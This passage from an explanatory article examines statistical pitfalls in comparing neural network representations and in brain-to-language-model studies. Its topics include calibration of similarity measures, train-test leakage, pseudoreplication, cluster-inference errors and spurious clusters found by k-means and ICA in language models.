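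The test takes little computing time. For CKA, a shuffle only reorders a similarity matrix that the researcher has already calculated, and 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an ordinary graphics card. But the test requires the inputs to be interchangeable. If the data include several frames from each video, for instance, the researcher has to keep those groups intact when shuffling.

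### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of image and language models with 1,024 pictures and captions, using 204 pairs of models from three language model families and five image model families. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, before | After |
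|---|---|---|
| CKA, linear | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first three measures are global, meaning they depend on the distances between all the inputs. Their trends weakened greatly or vanished, while the trends in shared neighbours barely changed. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that evidence for global convergence largely disappears. However, the correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is still moderate, so that trend is better described as much weaker than as absent.

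The second row helps separate the two effects. The standard correction removes most of the width effect, but the trend stayed at 0.65 until the researchers also calibrated the search across layers. Choosing the best layers therefore probably contributed a lot to the apparent convergence.

Calibration removed most of the evidence that the global similarity between image and language models increases with capability, but all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure.

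Gröger and colleagues proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. They describe it as a refinement. Two networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but the reverse is not true. The main evidence from Huh and colleagues survives this test because they had measured mutual nearest neighbours. Their broader claim, that models "measure distance between datapoints in a more and more alike way", has much less support.

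### How fine-grained the agreement is

The surviving result depends on what counts as a neighbour. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a set of only 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. If the set contains only a few cars, they will be neighbours of any other car in both the image model and the language model, because nothing else is closer. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbours in the image model might be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model might be captions about the same make.

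One test of convergence compared an image model, DINOv2, with a language model, OpenLLaMA. The two shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 items, but only 0.8% in a set of 15 million. That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for the larger set, but nearly all of the neighbours differ. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed in agreement as the set grew, so it is possible to pass the test. Agreement between the image and language models also held up when the number of neighbours was set at 1% of the items instead of ten.

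Koepke and colleagues infer that the models share broad categories and differ in how they arrange items within them. They argue that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is already a coarse measure, so the "local" agreement that survived calibration and the "global" agreement that faded may reflect the same overlap. They also found that stronger language models agree more with vision models, but that this trend levels off for more recent models.

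In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object to the contrast between local and global for another reason. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them, so comparing the two changes two things at once. They built a global measure that, like mutual nearest neighbours, records only which items are related. After calibration, it also showed convergence. The trend weakened, at both the local and global scales, when they also required the models to agree on distances.

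One of Gröger and colleagues' results fits this account. When they used a version of CKA that is sensitive to the exact distances between close neighbours, the scores for most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance. The important distinction may therefore be between relations and distances. Researchers have continued to propose new ways to compare models. In November 2026, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reported that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation in a different mathematical space.

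### Shared inputs make random networks look alike

Shuffling tests whether two sets of activations are related at all. Activations from two networks that process the same pictures usually are, even if neither network has learned anything. Similar pictures remain fairly similar after passing through a random layer, which is also why probes can succeed on random networks. Part of each network's similarity structure therefore comes from the pictures.

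Cui and colleagues demonstrated this with ResNet-18, a common image classifier. They made two random networks by adding a large amount of noise to the weights of a trained one. For comparison, they used the trained network and a copy of it trained further on a related set of images. They then measured CKA in the first layer, using 20 images.

| Pair of networks | CKA | CKA after correction |
|---|---|---|
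| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Trained network and its further-trained version | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Before correction, the random networks appeared more alike than the two related ones. To correct the scores, Cui and colleagues calculated a similarity matrix K₀ for the raw images. They then used a regression to remove its contribution from each network's matrix K:

K_corrected = K − αK₀,

where α is the value that leaves the smallest remainder. CKA on the corrected matrices reflects similarity that the raw pixels can't explain. With only 20 images, the width effect may also have raised the original scores.

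In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues trained 50 networks from scratch on small images and compared each with a network trained on a different, larger set. They counted the pairs whose similarity was significantly higher than in a null distribution of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA detected none of the 50 pairs when the random networks were made by adding noise, and 14 when they were made by shuffling weights. Corrected CKA detected all 50 in both cases. From the fifth block onward, neither version detected more than a few.

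Gröger and colleagues got a result that seems to conflict with this. When they gave the same inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks, calibrated CKA stayed at zero. However, their inputs were random numbers. Photographs have a much stronger similarity structure, with some pairs far more alike than others, which may explain the difference. Researchers should therefore compare a calibrated score on photographs with the score for untrained networks before attributing it to learning.

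### Easy features dominate the score

A similarity score gives the most weight to whatever causes the most variation in the activations, which need not be what matters most to the computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built networks in which they could compare the two. Each network received 32 binary inputs and had to output two features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even.

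The networks had one output for each feature and learned both features perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. A plot of the two largest principal components showed two clean clusters separated by the easy feature alone, so someone looking at it could reasonably conclude that the network computed only that feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's output for the easy feature was still perfect, but its output for the hard feature was no better than chance.

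CKA exaggerates the imbalance because it squares each feature's share of the variance. Suppose two networks both compute the same easy feature, which takes up 90% of the variance in each, but compute unrelated hard features with the other 10%. Their CKA with unlimited data would be

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.99.

A researcher would see almost perfect similarity between networks that do half of their work differently.

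Lampinen and colleagues also found the opposite error when they used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. Two networks that computed the same pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. Calibration can't correct this error, because the similarity in the dominant feature is real.

The bias can also favour the harder feature. Some image classifiers represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, and one common training method combined with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly reversed it. A researcher therefore can't apply a standard correction for easy features and has to measure how much variance each feature explains in the network being studied.

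### The same function can have different similarity structure

The errors described so far mostly make networks look too similar, but symmetry in the stimuli can also make equivalent networks look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle and have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred direction, less to directions on either side, and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away.

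Suppose the four test stimuli are also 90 degrees apart. If they line up with the neurons' preferences, each stimulus activates exactly one neuron, and no two stimuli have any activity in common. Now rotate all four preferences by 45 degrees. Each stimulus falls midway between two neurons and activates both, so it has one active neuron in common with each of its neighbours. In general, after a rotation of φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the similarity of neighbouring stimuli is

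sin φ × cos φ,

on a scale where a stimulus has a similarity of 1 with itself. This is 0 with no rotation and 0.5 at 45 degrees. The CKA between these two versions on the four stimuli is only 0.82, although a suitable linear readout can recover the direction perfectly from either one.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such rotations leave performance unchanged on any task that treats all directions alike, provided the readout rotates too. But the similarity matrix stays the same only if the change is a rotation in the space of neural activity, which it generally isn't for nonlinear neurons. They found the same problem in networks trained on images, where the symmetry is less obvious. In tasks where some directions are more important than others, such as recognizing whether a picture is upright, the difference between the codes may matter.

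Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that the problem doesn't require symmetric stimuli. Consider a linear network with one hidden layer, which calculates its output from an input x as W₂W₁x. Choose any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is unchanged, since

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

However, the hidden activity changes from W₁x to QW₁x. If Q makes one hidden direction ten times larger, the variance along that direction rises a hundredfold, and the direction can dominate a similarity score.

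To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network to recognize handwritten digits. They then altered its weights so that its hidden activity for 1,024 training images, displayed as a picture, looked like two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before. In other experiments, they changed the similarity matrix while preserving the network's output exactly, for example by adding hidden neurons that did not affect later layers.

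Training favours some of these solutions over others. Braun and colleagues proved that in their linear networks, the solutions most robust to noise in the weights all have the same similarity matrix, which is determined by the training data. Requiring robustness to noisy inputs or good performance on new data doesn't determine the matrix in this way. If training favours small or robust weights, independently trained networks may develop similar representations for that reason. Their similarity would then be evidence about how they were trained as well as about what they compute.

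### Claims that need a further test

A calibrated score above zero shows that, on the chosen inputs, two models' similarity structures match better than they would if the researcher paired the inputs at random. If the calibration included the search across layers, the result also allows for choosing the best pair. Stronger claims require other evidence:

| Claim | Further test |
|---|---|
| Training produced the similarity | Repeat the comparison with untrained networks |
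| The models agree on fine detail | Use many more inputs and keep the number of neighbours fixed |
| Both models represent a particular property | Measure that property separately in each model |
| Both models use that property | Change its representation and check whether the output changes |
| One model can use the other's representation | Connect the two models and measure performance |

Lampinen and colleagues carried out the fourth test on one of their networks by shifting the hidden activity along the direction that represented the hard feature. The shift reversed the network's answers about the hard feature without affecting those about the easy one. The hard feature clearly had a causal role, even though it accounted for little of the variance.

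In the last test, called model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map, then check how well the combined network performs. Huh and colleagues cite a study in which a single linear map between an image model and a language model was enough to get good results in describing pictures. The map can amplify a feature that accounts for little variance, and in the linear example from Braun and colleagues it could undo Q completely. A successful stitch shows that the second network can use information from the first, but the two networks may have computed that information in different ways.

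## Predicting brain activity from language models when test data are not independent

RSA compares two systems without fitting one to the other. A brain score instead measures how well a regression can predict recorded brain activity from a language model's activations. Researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. Give the model the text that people read or heard during the recording, and store the activations of one layer.
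2. On part of the data, fit a linear regression that predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the layer's units.
3. Predict the responses to the remaining text, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
4. Divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that any predictor could reach with such noisy recordings.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, calculated brain scores for 43 language models on three sets of recordings. GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model that predicts each word from the words before it, reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling on two sets and 32% on the third. The ceilings were low. In the data set that Schrimpf and colleagues considered most reliable, a perfect score required a correlation of only 0.32. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain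 scores (r = 0.44), but models that were better at other language tasks did not. Even with random weights, GPT2-XL scored about 51% on average.

Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language and that the transformer architecture itself contributes to the match between models and brain activity. Both conclusions depend on the test data in the third step being independent of the training data.

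### How a shuffled split leaks information

In the most reliable data set, people read short passages, usually four sentences long, one sentence at a time. A contiguous split holds out whole passages for testing. Schrimpf and colleagues used a shuffled split, which assigns individual sentences to training or testing at random. If a shuffled split holds out an eighth of 384 such sentences, the training data will include at least one other sentence from the same passage for 99.8% of the test sentences.

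Neighbouring sentences produce similar brain responses, partly because they share a topic and partly because the recorded signal changes slowly whatever the person is reading. Suppose the training data include three sentences from a passage, for which a voxel's responses are 1.1, 1.3 and 1.2, and the test data include a fourth. If the language model represents all four sentences alike, the regression will predict about 1.2 for the fourth, regardless of what the sentences mean.

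If ρ is the correlation between a voxel's responses to any two sentences of the same passage, the average of three responses correlates with the fourth at

ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/3).

With ρ = 0.2, this is 0.29, close to the ceiling of 0.32, even though the prediction uses only the identity of the passage. If the researcher holds out the whole passage, its identity predicts nothing.

Schrimpf and colleagues found little overlap in words or phrases between the training and test sentences, but comparing the text can't detect similarity between the brain responses.

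### A baseline that contains no language

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) measured the leak on the same three data sets. They built a baseline called OASM, which gives each sentence its own feature and then blurs these features across neighbouring sentences in the same passage, so sentences from different passages share no features. OASM therefore encodes which sentences were close together in time but nothing about their words.

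With shuffled splits, OASM predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better, and GPT2-XL was not significantly better on any data set. With contiguous splits, OASM's score was zero by construction. GPT2-XL's score fell but remained significantly above zero, so the leak did not account for all of its success.

Shuffling also changed which layers seemed most like the brain. In the passage data, scores from shuffled and contiguous splits were negatively correlated across GPT2-XL's 48 layers (−0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens in each sentence). Early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, while middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Subtracting a constant from every score therefore can't correct for the leak.

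With contiguous splits of these data sets, the correlation Schrimpf and colleagues reported between next-word prediction and brain score was no longer significant among models that take a word's context into account. It was significant only when Hadidi and colleagues included static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears. GPT-style models also lost their consistent advantage over models such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a word.

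### How much position and word rate explain

A contiguous split removes the leakage between neighbouring samples, but brain responses may still depend on simple properties of the text. Hadidi and colleagues tested a second baseline that contained only position (such as whether a sentence came first or last in its passage) and word rate (such as the number of words in the sentence). For the passage data, they added static word embeddings.

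To find how much of a language model's success a baseline accounts for, they compared the variance explained by the model, by the baseline and by a regression using both:

share accounted for = 1 − (R²_both − R²_baseline) / R²_model.

If GPT2-XL alone explained 5% of the variance, the baseline 4.5% and both together 5.25%, the baseline would account for 85% of GPT2-XL's result.

| Recordings | OASM's share of trained GPT2-XL, shuffled split | Simple features' share of trained GPT2-XL, contiguous split | Position and word rate's share of untrained GPT2-XL, contiguous split |
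|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 10 people reading passages | Over 80% | Over 85%, with word embeddings | Over 98% |
| Electrodes on the brain, 5 people reading 52 sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% | Over 98% |
| fMRI, 5 people hearing 8 stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Over 98% |

Adding trained GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions for about 3.4% of voxels in the passage data, 4.7% of electrodes, and none of the brain regions in the story data. The story result is less certain than it looks because GPT2-XL explained so little variance there that the share is unstable.

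*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, explains how an untrained network can encode a sentence's position and length. GPT2-XL adds a distinct vector for each position in the text, so sentences at the same position get similar representations even if these vectors are random. A nonlinear function in the first layer also gives every token's vector a small positive average. When researchers sum the vectors in a sentence, this average accumulates with each token, so the total reflects the sentence's length. An untrained network's high brain score is therefore weak evidence that its architecture processes language as the brain does.

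The trained network is harder to judge. In the electrode data, activity in many places rises from word to word as a person builds up the meaning of a sentence. A word's position in the sentence predicts this rise, but the brain may be responding to meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that these data can't separate the effects of position and meaning.

### Results outside the three data sets

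The study's 2025 preprint was titled *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), Nastase, who also studies language models and the brain, agreed that shuffled splits had undermined core results but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field, as some had after the "voodoo correlations" dispute. Nastase spot-checked well-known papers, and most seemed to have used contiguous splits or entirely new test stories.

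The journal version includes a count that supports this. Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies with shuffled splits, only one of which clearly said so. Among 28 studies that used other data sets, only one used shuffled splits.

Nastase also noted that other researchers had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in larger samples, including an fMRI sample of 100 people. The three disputed data sets have five or ten people each, and two of them use short, isolated texts. They also include only voxels or electrodes selected with a language localizer, which tends to select those that respond strongly to all sentences. A brain score depends on how the response varies between sentences. The link may therefore be real even though these data don't support it.

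More recent work has found that language models still predict brain activity under a stricter split, but that this is weaker evidence of shared computation than researchers had hoped. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They held out one complete scanning run of about ten minutes at a time. The models still predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages, but static word embeddings did about as well as contextual ones, and most layers performed similarly. The models received only one sentence of context at a time, which may have limited the advantage of contextual embeddings.

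Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between models and brains persisted with fewer dimensions and a different similarity measure. The correlations were specific to models trained on human language, which is evidence against a purely generic explanation. They also depended on the models having positional information, so position remains a plausible part of the explanation.

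Even with independent test data, the model that predicts best may not be the one that works most like the brain. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested this with 20 vision models and human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. The researchers generated artificial judgements from each model in turn, then checked which model predicted them best. The model that generated the judgements came first less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements, partly because the fitted linear map changed how the models arranged the objects.

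### Dependent measurements are not extra samples

Treating dependent measurements as independent also makes results look more certain than they are. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication, and Makin and Orban de Xivry call it inflating the units of analysis. In Lazic's example of ten rats tested on three days, treating the 30 measurements as independent gives p = 0.045, while the correct degrees of freedom give p = 0.069. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, Lazic found pseudoreplication in 12% of papers and suspected it in another 36%.

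With ten measurements in each of two groups and a correlation of 0.3 between measurements in the same group, the variance of each group's average is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be for independent measurements. The variance estimated from the spread within each group is also too small, averaging 0.7 times the true value. A t-test that assumes independence therefore gives t-values about √(3.7/0.7) = 2.3 times too large, and at the 0.05 threshold it produces a false positive 37% of the time.

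The same arithmetic applies to probes. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 10,000 tokens, 100 from each of 100 documents, and the probe's successes have a correlation of 0.05 within a document. The effective number of independent tokens is

10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 1,680.

The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is then 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.5. Taking more tokens from the same documents cannot raise the effective number above 100/0.05 = 2,000, so the researcher needs more documents.

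A clean split between training and test documents doesn't fix this, because the test tokens are still related to one another. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) deals with both problems in a study of probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. It keeps all answers to a question on the same side of the split, and calculates confidence intervals by resampling questions instead of answers. Related rows in the training and test data had inflated some earlier results.

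### How much leakage changes probe scores

Researchers who repeated probe analyses with related items kept together often found that the leak had a small effect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors from five models' activations. Putting all variants of each problem in the same fold changed the probes' AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by at most 0.003. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) trained probes to detect false answers to 1,138 financial questions about 278 documents. Splitting by question instead of by document raised AUROC by up to 0.03. In a pilot on other questions, a probe on a network with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.625, so using the chance level of 0.5 as a baseline would have been a larger mistake than splitting by question.

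In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models long sequences of letters generated by processes with hidden states. They trained probes to predict the probability of each hidden state, given the letters so far, from the models' activations. These probabilities often change slowly, so a random split places test positions between very similar training positions. The choice of test data had little effect on the median R² across all models and processes, which was 0.986 with a random split, 0.970 with a contiguous split and 0.976 on new sequences. The one large exception was a slowly changing process in Qwen3.5-9B, for which the values were 0.88, 0.64 and 0.74.

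Leakage may not explain all of that drop. Balcells and colleagues suggest that a short contiguous stretch may contain too few of the possible hidden-state probabilities for the probe to learn from, though they haven't tested this. Some brain researchers have defended shuffled splits on similar grounds, because shuffling exposes the regression to more topics. Hadidi and colleagues avoided the trade-off by holding out whole passages while keeping other passages on the same topics in the training data.

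Leakage can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each example had two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe tended to give the test version the wrong label. Its accuracy at one layer was 24%, compared with 56% when both versions were kept in the same set. A researcher using the random-split scores to choose a layer could have rejected a useful one.

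Finding a leak doesn't prove that it caused a high score. *PRISM* (2026) examined a published probe that was meant to detect when a model knows it is being tested and had an accuracy of 95.1%. In a reconstruction of the probe's data split, 194 of 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in the training data. But a classifier that only counted words reached 96.5% on that split, and still reached 96.0% when duplicates were removed and related prompts were kept together. A leak therefore isn't needed to explain the probe's accuracy, but that accuracy is also no evidence of an internal state beyond the words in the text, such as "test" and "hypothetical".

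More flexible classifiers may be at greater risk of inflated scores. *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026) trained classifiers on features of text, not on a network's activations. Ignoring which document each example came from inflated scores by 15 percentage points for logistic regression, a common choice for linear probes. The inflation reached 37 points for a method based on decision trees, which can more easily memorize patterns specific to a document.

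Keeping related items on the same side of a split requires knowing where they came from. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) studied a mathematics benchmark with templates at three levels of difficulty, all drawn from the same 100 questions. The researchers first split the templates separately at each level. No template appeared on both sides, but most of the roughly 35 questions behind one side's templates also had templates on the other side. The researchers therefore had to split again by question.

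As with selecting voxels, the right split between training and test data depends on the claim. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct language from brain recordings, describes studies that tested decoders on new people but with sentences from the training data. Such a test can support a claim about new people reading those same sentences, but not about new sentences.

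## Dividing a model into functional regions, and clusters that are not there

Parcellation divides a brain into regions that researchers treat as single items. With a map of 200 regions, a researcher can replace 100,000 voxels with 200 average signals, which reduces noise and makes the multiple comparisons problem much smaller. Unlike a functional localizer, a parcellation covers the whole brain. It groups voxels whose activity rises and falls together, often using scans of people at rest.

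The simplest way to divide the brain into functional regions is to use a clustering algorithm such as k-means. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the data. It assigns each voxel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its voxels, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Other researchers look for densely connected communities in a graph of the brain's connections, or use independent component analysis (ICA), the method that interpretability researchers have borrowed most directly.

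### How independent component analysis works

ICA treats each recorded signal as a mixture of hidden sources. If one voxel records 2a + b and another records a + 3b, ICA tries to recover a and b from the two recordings alone. For many voxels, the model is X = AS, where X contains the recordings, S the sources and A the mixing weights. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, describe a common version of the algorithm:

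1. Subtract each signal's average, then transform the signals so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Find the weighted combination of signals whose values look least like a normal distribution. A mixture of independent sources usually looks more normal than the sources themselves, so this combination is a good guess at a single source.
3. Repeat until there are k components, keeping them uncorrelated with one another.
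4. For each component, keep only the voxels with large weights. Neuroscientists call this set a functional network.

Unlike k-means, ICA can put a voxel in several networks or in none. Both methods require the researcher to choose k, and k-means returns k groups whatever the data contain. ICA also generally returns k components from normally distributed noise. No combination of such signals is truly less normal than any other, so random fluctuations determine which components it returns.

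Different choices produce different maps. A widely used brain map that Yeo and colleagues published in 2011 has versions with seven and 17 networks, both from the same 1,000 people. Researchers cannot pick the best map just by checking how similar the voxels within each region are, because smaller regions nearly always score higher. A clustering algorithm also groups voxels partly because their noise happened to match in that scan, so the similarity is lower in a new scan. Judging a map on the data used to make it is therefore a form of double dipping.

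### False clusters of activation

Neuroimagers use "cluster" in two ways, each with a well-known error. In an activation study, a cluster is a patch of neighbouring voxels that all respond to a task. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that a Bonferroni correction for roughly 50,000 voxels misses many real effects because it treats neighbouring voxels as independent. Researchers therefore often test whole clusters. They keep the voxels that pass a first threshold, such as p < 0.01, and then test whether any patch of these voxels is larger than chance would produce. This method corrects for multiple comparisons if the cluster size expected by chance is calculated correctly, unlike the fixed ten-voxel minimum that Bennett and colleagues criticized.

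Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested that calculation on real scans. They analysed resting scans of 499 healthy people from Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu as if the people had been doing a task, so any significant group result was a false positive. They also compared random groups of healthy people with each other. Across 3 million analyses, they counted how often three popular software packages found at least one significant cluster, which should have happened 5% of the time.

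Tests of single voxels were conservative, but tests of clusters produced far too many false positives when the first threshold was p < 0.01, with rates of up to 70%. A first threshold of p < 0.001 brought the rates much closer to 5%, though they remained too high in some of the data.

*Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), a follow-up, attributes the errors to the software's assumptions that the correlation between voxels falls off with distance along a normal curve and that scans are equally smooth everywhere. In real scans, the correlation extends much further and the smoothness varies, so noise forms large clusters more often than these assumptions predict. A permutation test needs neither assumption. It gave correct false positive rates for comparisons between groups but sometimes failed for tests of a single group. The follow-up traces these failures to artifacts,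 such as a signal from a large vein, that appear in the same place in many people. Rates returned to about 5% after the researchers used ICA to remove the artifacts and tested for both increases and decreases.

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that cluster tests fail only with a low first threshold, a known limitation. They also objected that everyone had been given the same imaginary task schedule, so the "false" positives might reflect something people really did at the same moments. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues gave each person a different random schedule, and the false-positive rates did not fall. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Commentary: Cluster failure*, added that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample the scans.

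*Cluster failure* originally stated that its results called some 40,000 studies into question. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson soon replaced that figure with "a number of fMRI studies" (NISOx blog, *Errata for Cluster failure*, 2016). The 2018 paper estimates that about 2,500 of 23,000 fMRI papers, just over 10%, used the lenient threshold with the faulty calculation. Many of those papers' findings may still be true. Eklund and colleagues advise being most skeptical of uncorrected results and of clusters that barely reached significance.

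The same error can occur when an interpretability researcher treats a run of neighbouring layers as a single finding. Suppose a probe beats chance at p < 0.05 in four consecutive layers. If the layers were independent, the probability of getting this result by luck in those four layers would be 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. But the residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next. If all four layers held the same information, the probability would be 5%. A permutation test avoids the problem if the researcher records the longest run of significant layers after each shuffle.

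### Groups in data that have none

In a parcellation, a cluster is a group of items that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The typical error here is to mistake a continuous range for separate groups. Suppose 100 units have scores for how strongly they prefer mathematical text to conversation, and the scores follow one normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. There are no groups, only more and less mathematical units. Asked for two groups, k-means cuts the range near zero. The groups then have averages of about −0.80 and 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60 each, so a t-test between them gives

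t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(2/50)) ≈ 13.

The p-value is below 10⁻²⁰. Asking for more groups makes the result look even better, because each group covers a narrower range:

| Groups requested | Share of variation between groups |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 8 | 97% |

Splitting the data solves most double dipping, but not this problem. If the researcher assigned 100 new units to the same two groups by their scores, the t-value would again be about 13 and the share about 64%, even though the scores have no gap at the cut.

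If the 100 scores came from two equal groups four standard deviations apart, splitting them would account for about 81% of the variation, compared with 64% for a continuous range. If the groups were only two standard deviations apart, the split would account for 68%. With 100 units, the 64% varies by chance by about three percentage points in either direction, so the researcher would usually be unable to detect groups that close together.

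This comparison was central to a dispute about subtypes of depression. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale and colleagues (2017) selected brain connections that correlated with patients' symptoms, combined them into two scores that correlated strongly with the symptoms, and clustered patients on these scores. They reported four subtypes, which differed in how well patients responded to magnetic stimulation of the brain.

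Dinga and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure with 187 people who had depression or anxiety. The connections again seemed to correlate strongly with symptoms, but the correlation was not significant once the permutation test included the step that selected the connections, and it did not hold in people left out of the analysis. To test the subtypes, they simulated data with no groups, using a single normal distribution with the same overall shape as the real scores. They clustered each simulated data set the same way and measured how well separated the resulting clusters were. The clusters in the real data were no better separated than those in the simulations.

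This result means that the clustering procedure produces convincing subtypes whether or not they exist. It doesn't prove that depression has no subtypes, particularly since the new sample was small and included people with anxiety. The treatment result is better evidence for subtypes, because the clustering didn't use treatment outcomes. However, if response to treatment varied gradually along either score, splitting the patients at any point on that score would produce groups with different response rates.

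### Functional networks in language models

Liu, Gao and colleagues applied ICA to three language models, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B. They treated the outputs of the models' feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, as if they were voxels. They first ran ICA on a combined set of 100 samples from each of four data sets (news, Wikipedia, mathematics and computer code) to obtain ten "template" networks. They then ran ICA separately on another 100 samples from each data set and checked whether the templates reappeared. They counted two networks as a match when more than 20% of the units in either network were in both.

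The matches total 2,716 in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen and only 19 in ChatGLM3. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their work more finely, so ten components from one short text are too few to recover the templates. This may be right, but testing it would require more components and longer texts. Until then, the ChatGLM3 results provide almost no evidence of recurring networks.

They chose the 20% cutoff because networks above it looked reasonably similar by eye, and they did not compare the counts with a null model. Random placement is easy to rule out for GPT-2, since two random sets of 40 units out of 9,216 would overlap by about 0.2%. But language models often have a few units with much larger activations than the rest, and these could appear in many components without forming a functional group. In one experiment, the sizes of the ten GPT-2 networks added up to 366 units. For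 another experiment with ten networks from the same news data, they list only 86 distinct units. If both experiments used the same networks, the average unit belonged to about four of them, which is hard to reconcile with a division into distinct regions.

A suitable null would keep each unit's average activation and its correlations with other units, but contain no independent sources. The researcher could generate normally distributed data with the same averages and covariances, run ICA on them, and count matches as before. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network would show whether training produced the recurring networks.

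Liu and colleagues also masked the networks, setting their units to zero, and measured how well a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the task could sort news articles by topic:

| Units masked | Number of units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86% |
| Network 5 | 36 | 57% |
| Network 9 | 15 | 68% |
| Network 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Network 10 | 72 | 85% |
| All ten networks | Under 2% of the total | 56% |
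| Random units | 15% of the total | 85% |

Masking four of the ten networks caused large drops in accuracy, while masking any of the other six lowered it by about two percentage points or less. The results rule out the possibility that masking any small set of units would do equal damage, but they don't show that the networks are functional regions. As with functional localizers, a fairer control would mask other units in the same layers whose activations are equally large.

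The damage in the larger models was also too general to reveal what any network does. Masking all ten networks in Qwen reduced its accuracy to zero on five of seven tasks, including one where random guessing would score about 50%. A score that far below guessing suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers. To identify a functional region, a researcher needs to find a network whose masking impairs performance on some tasks but not others.

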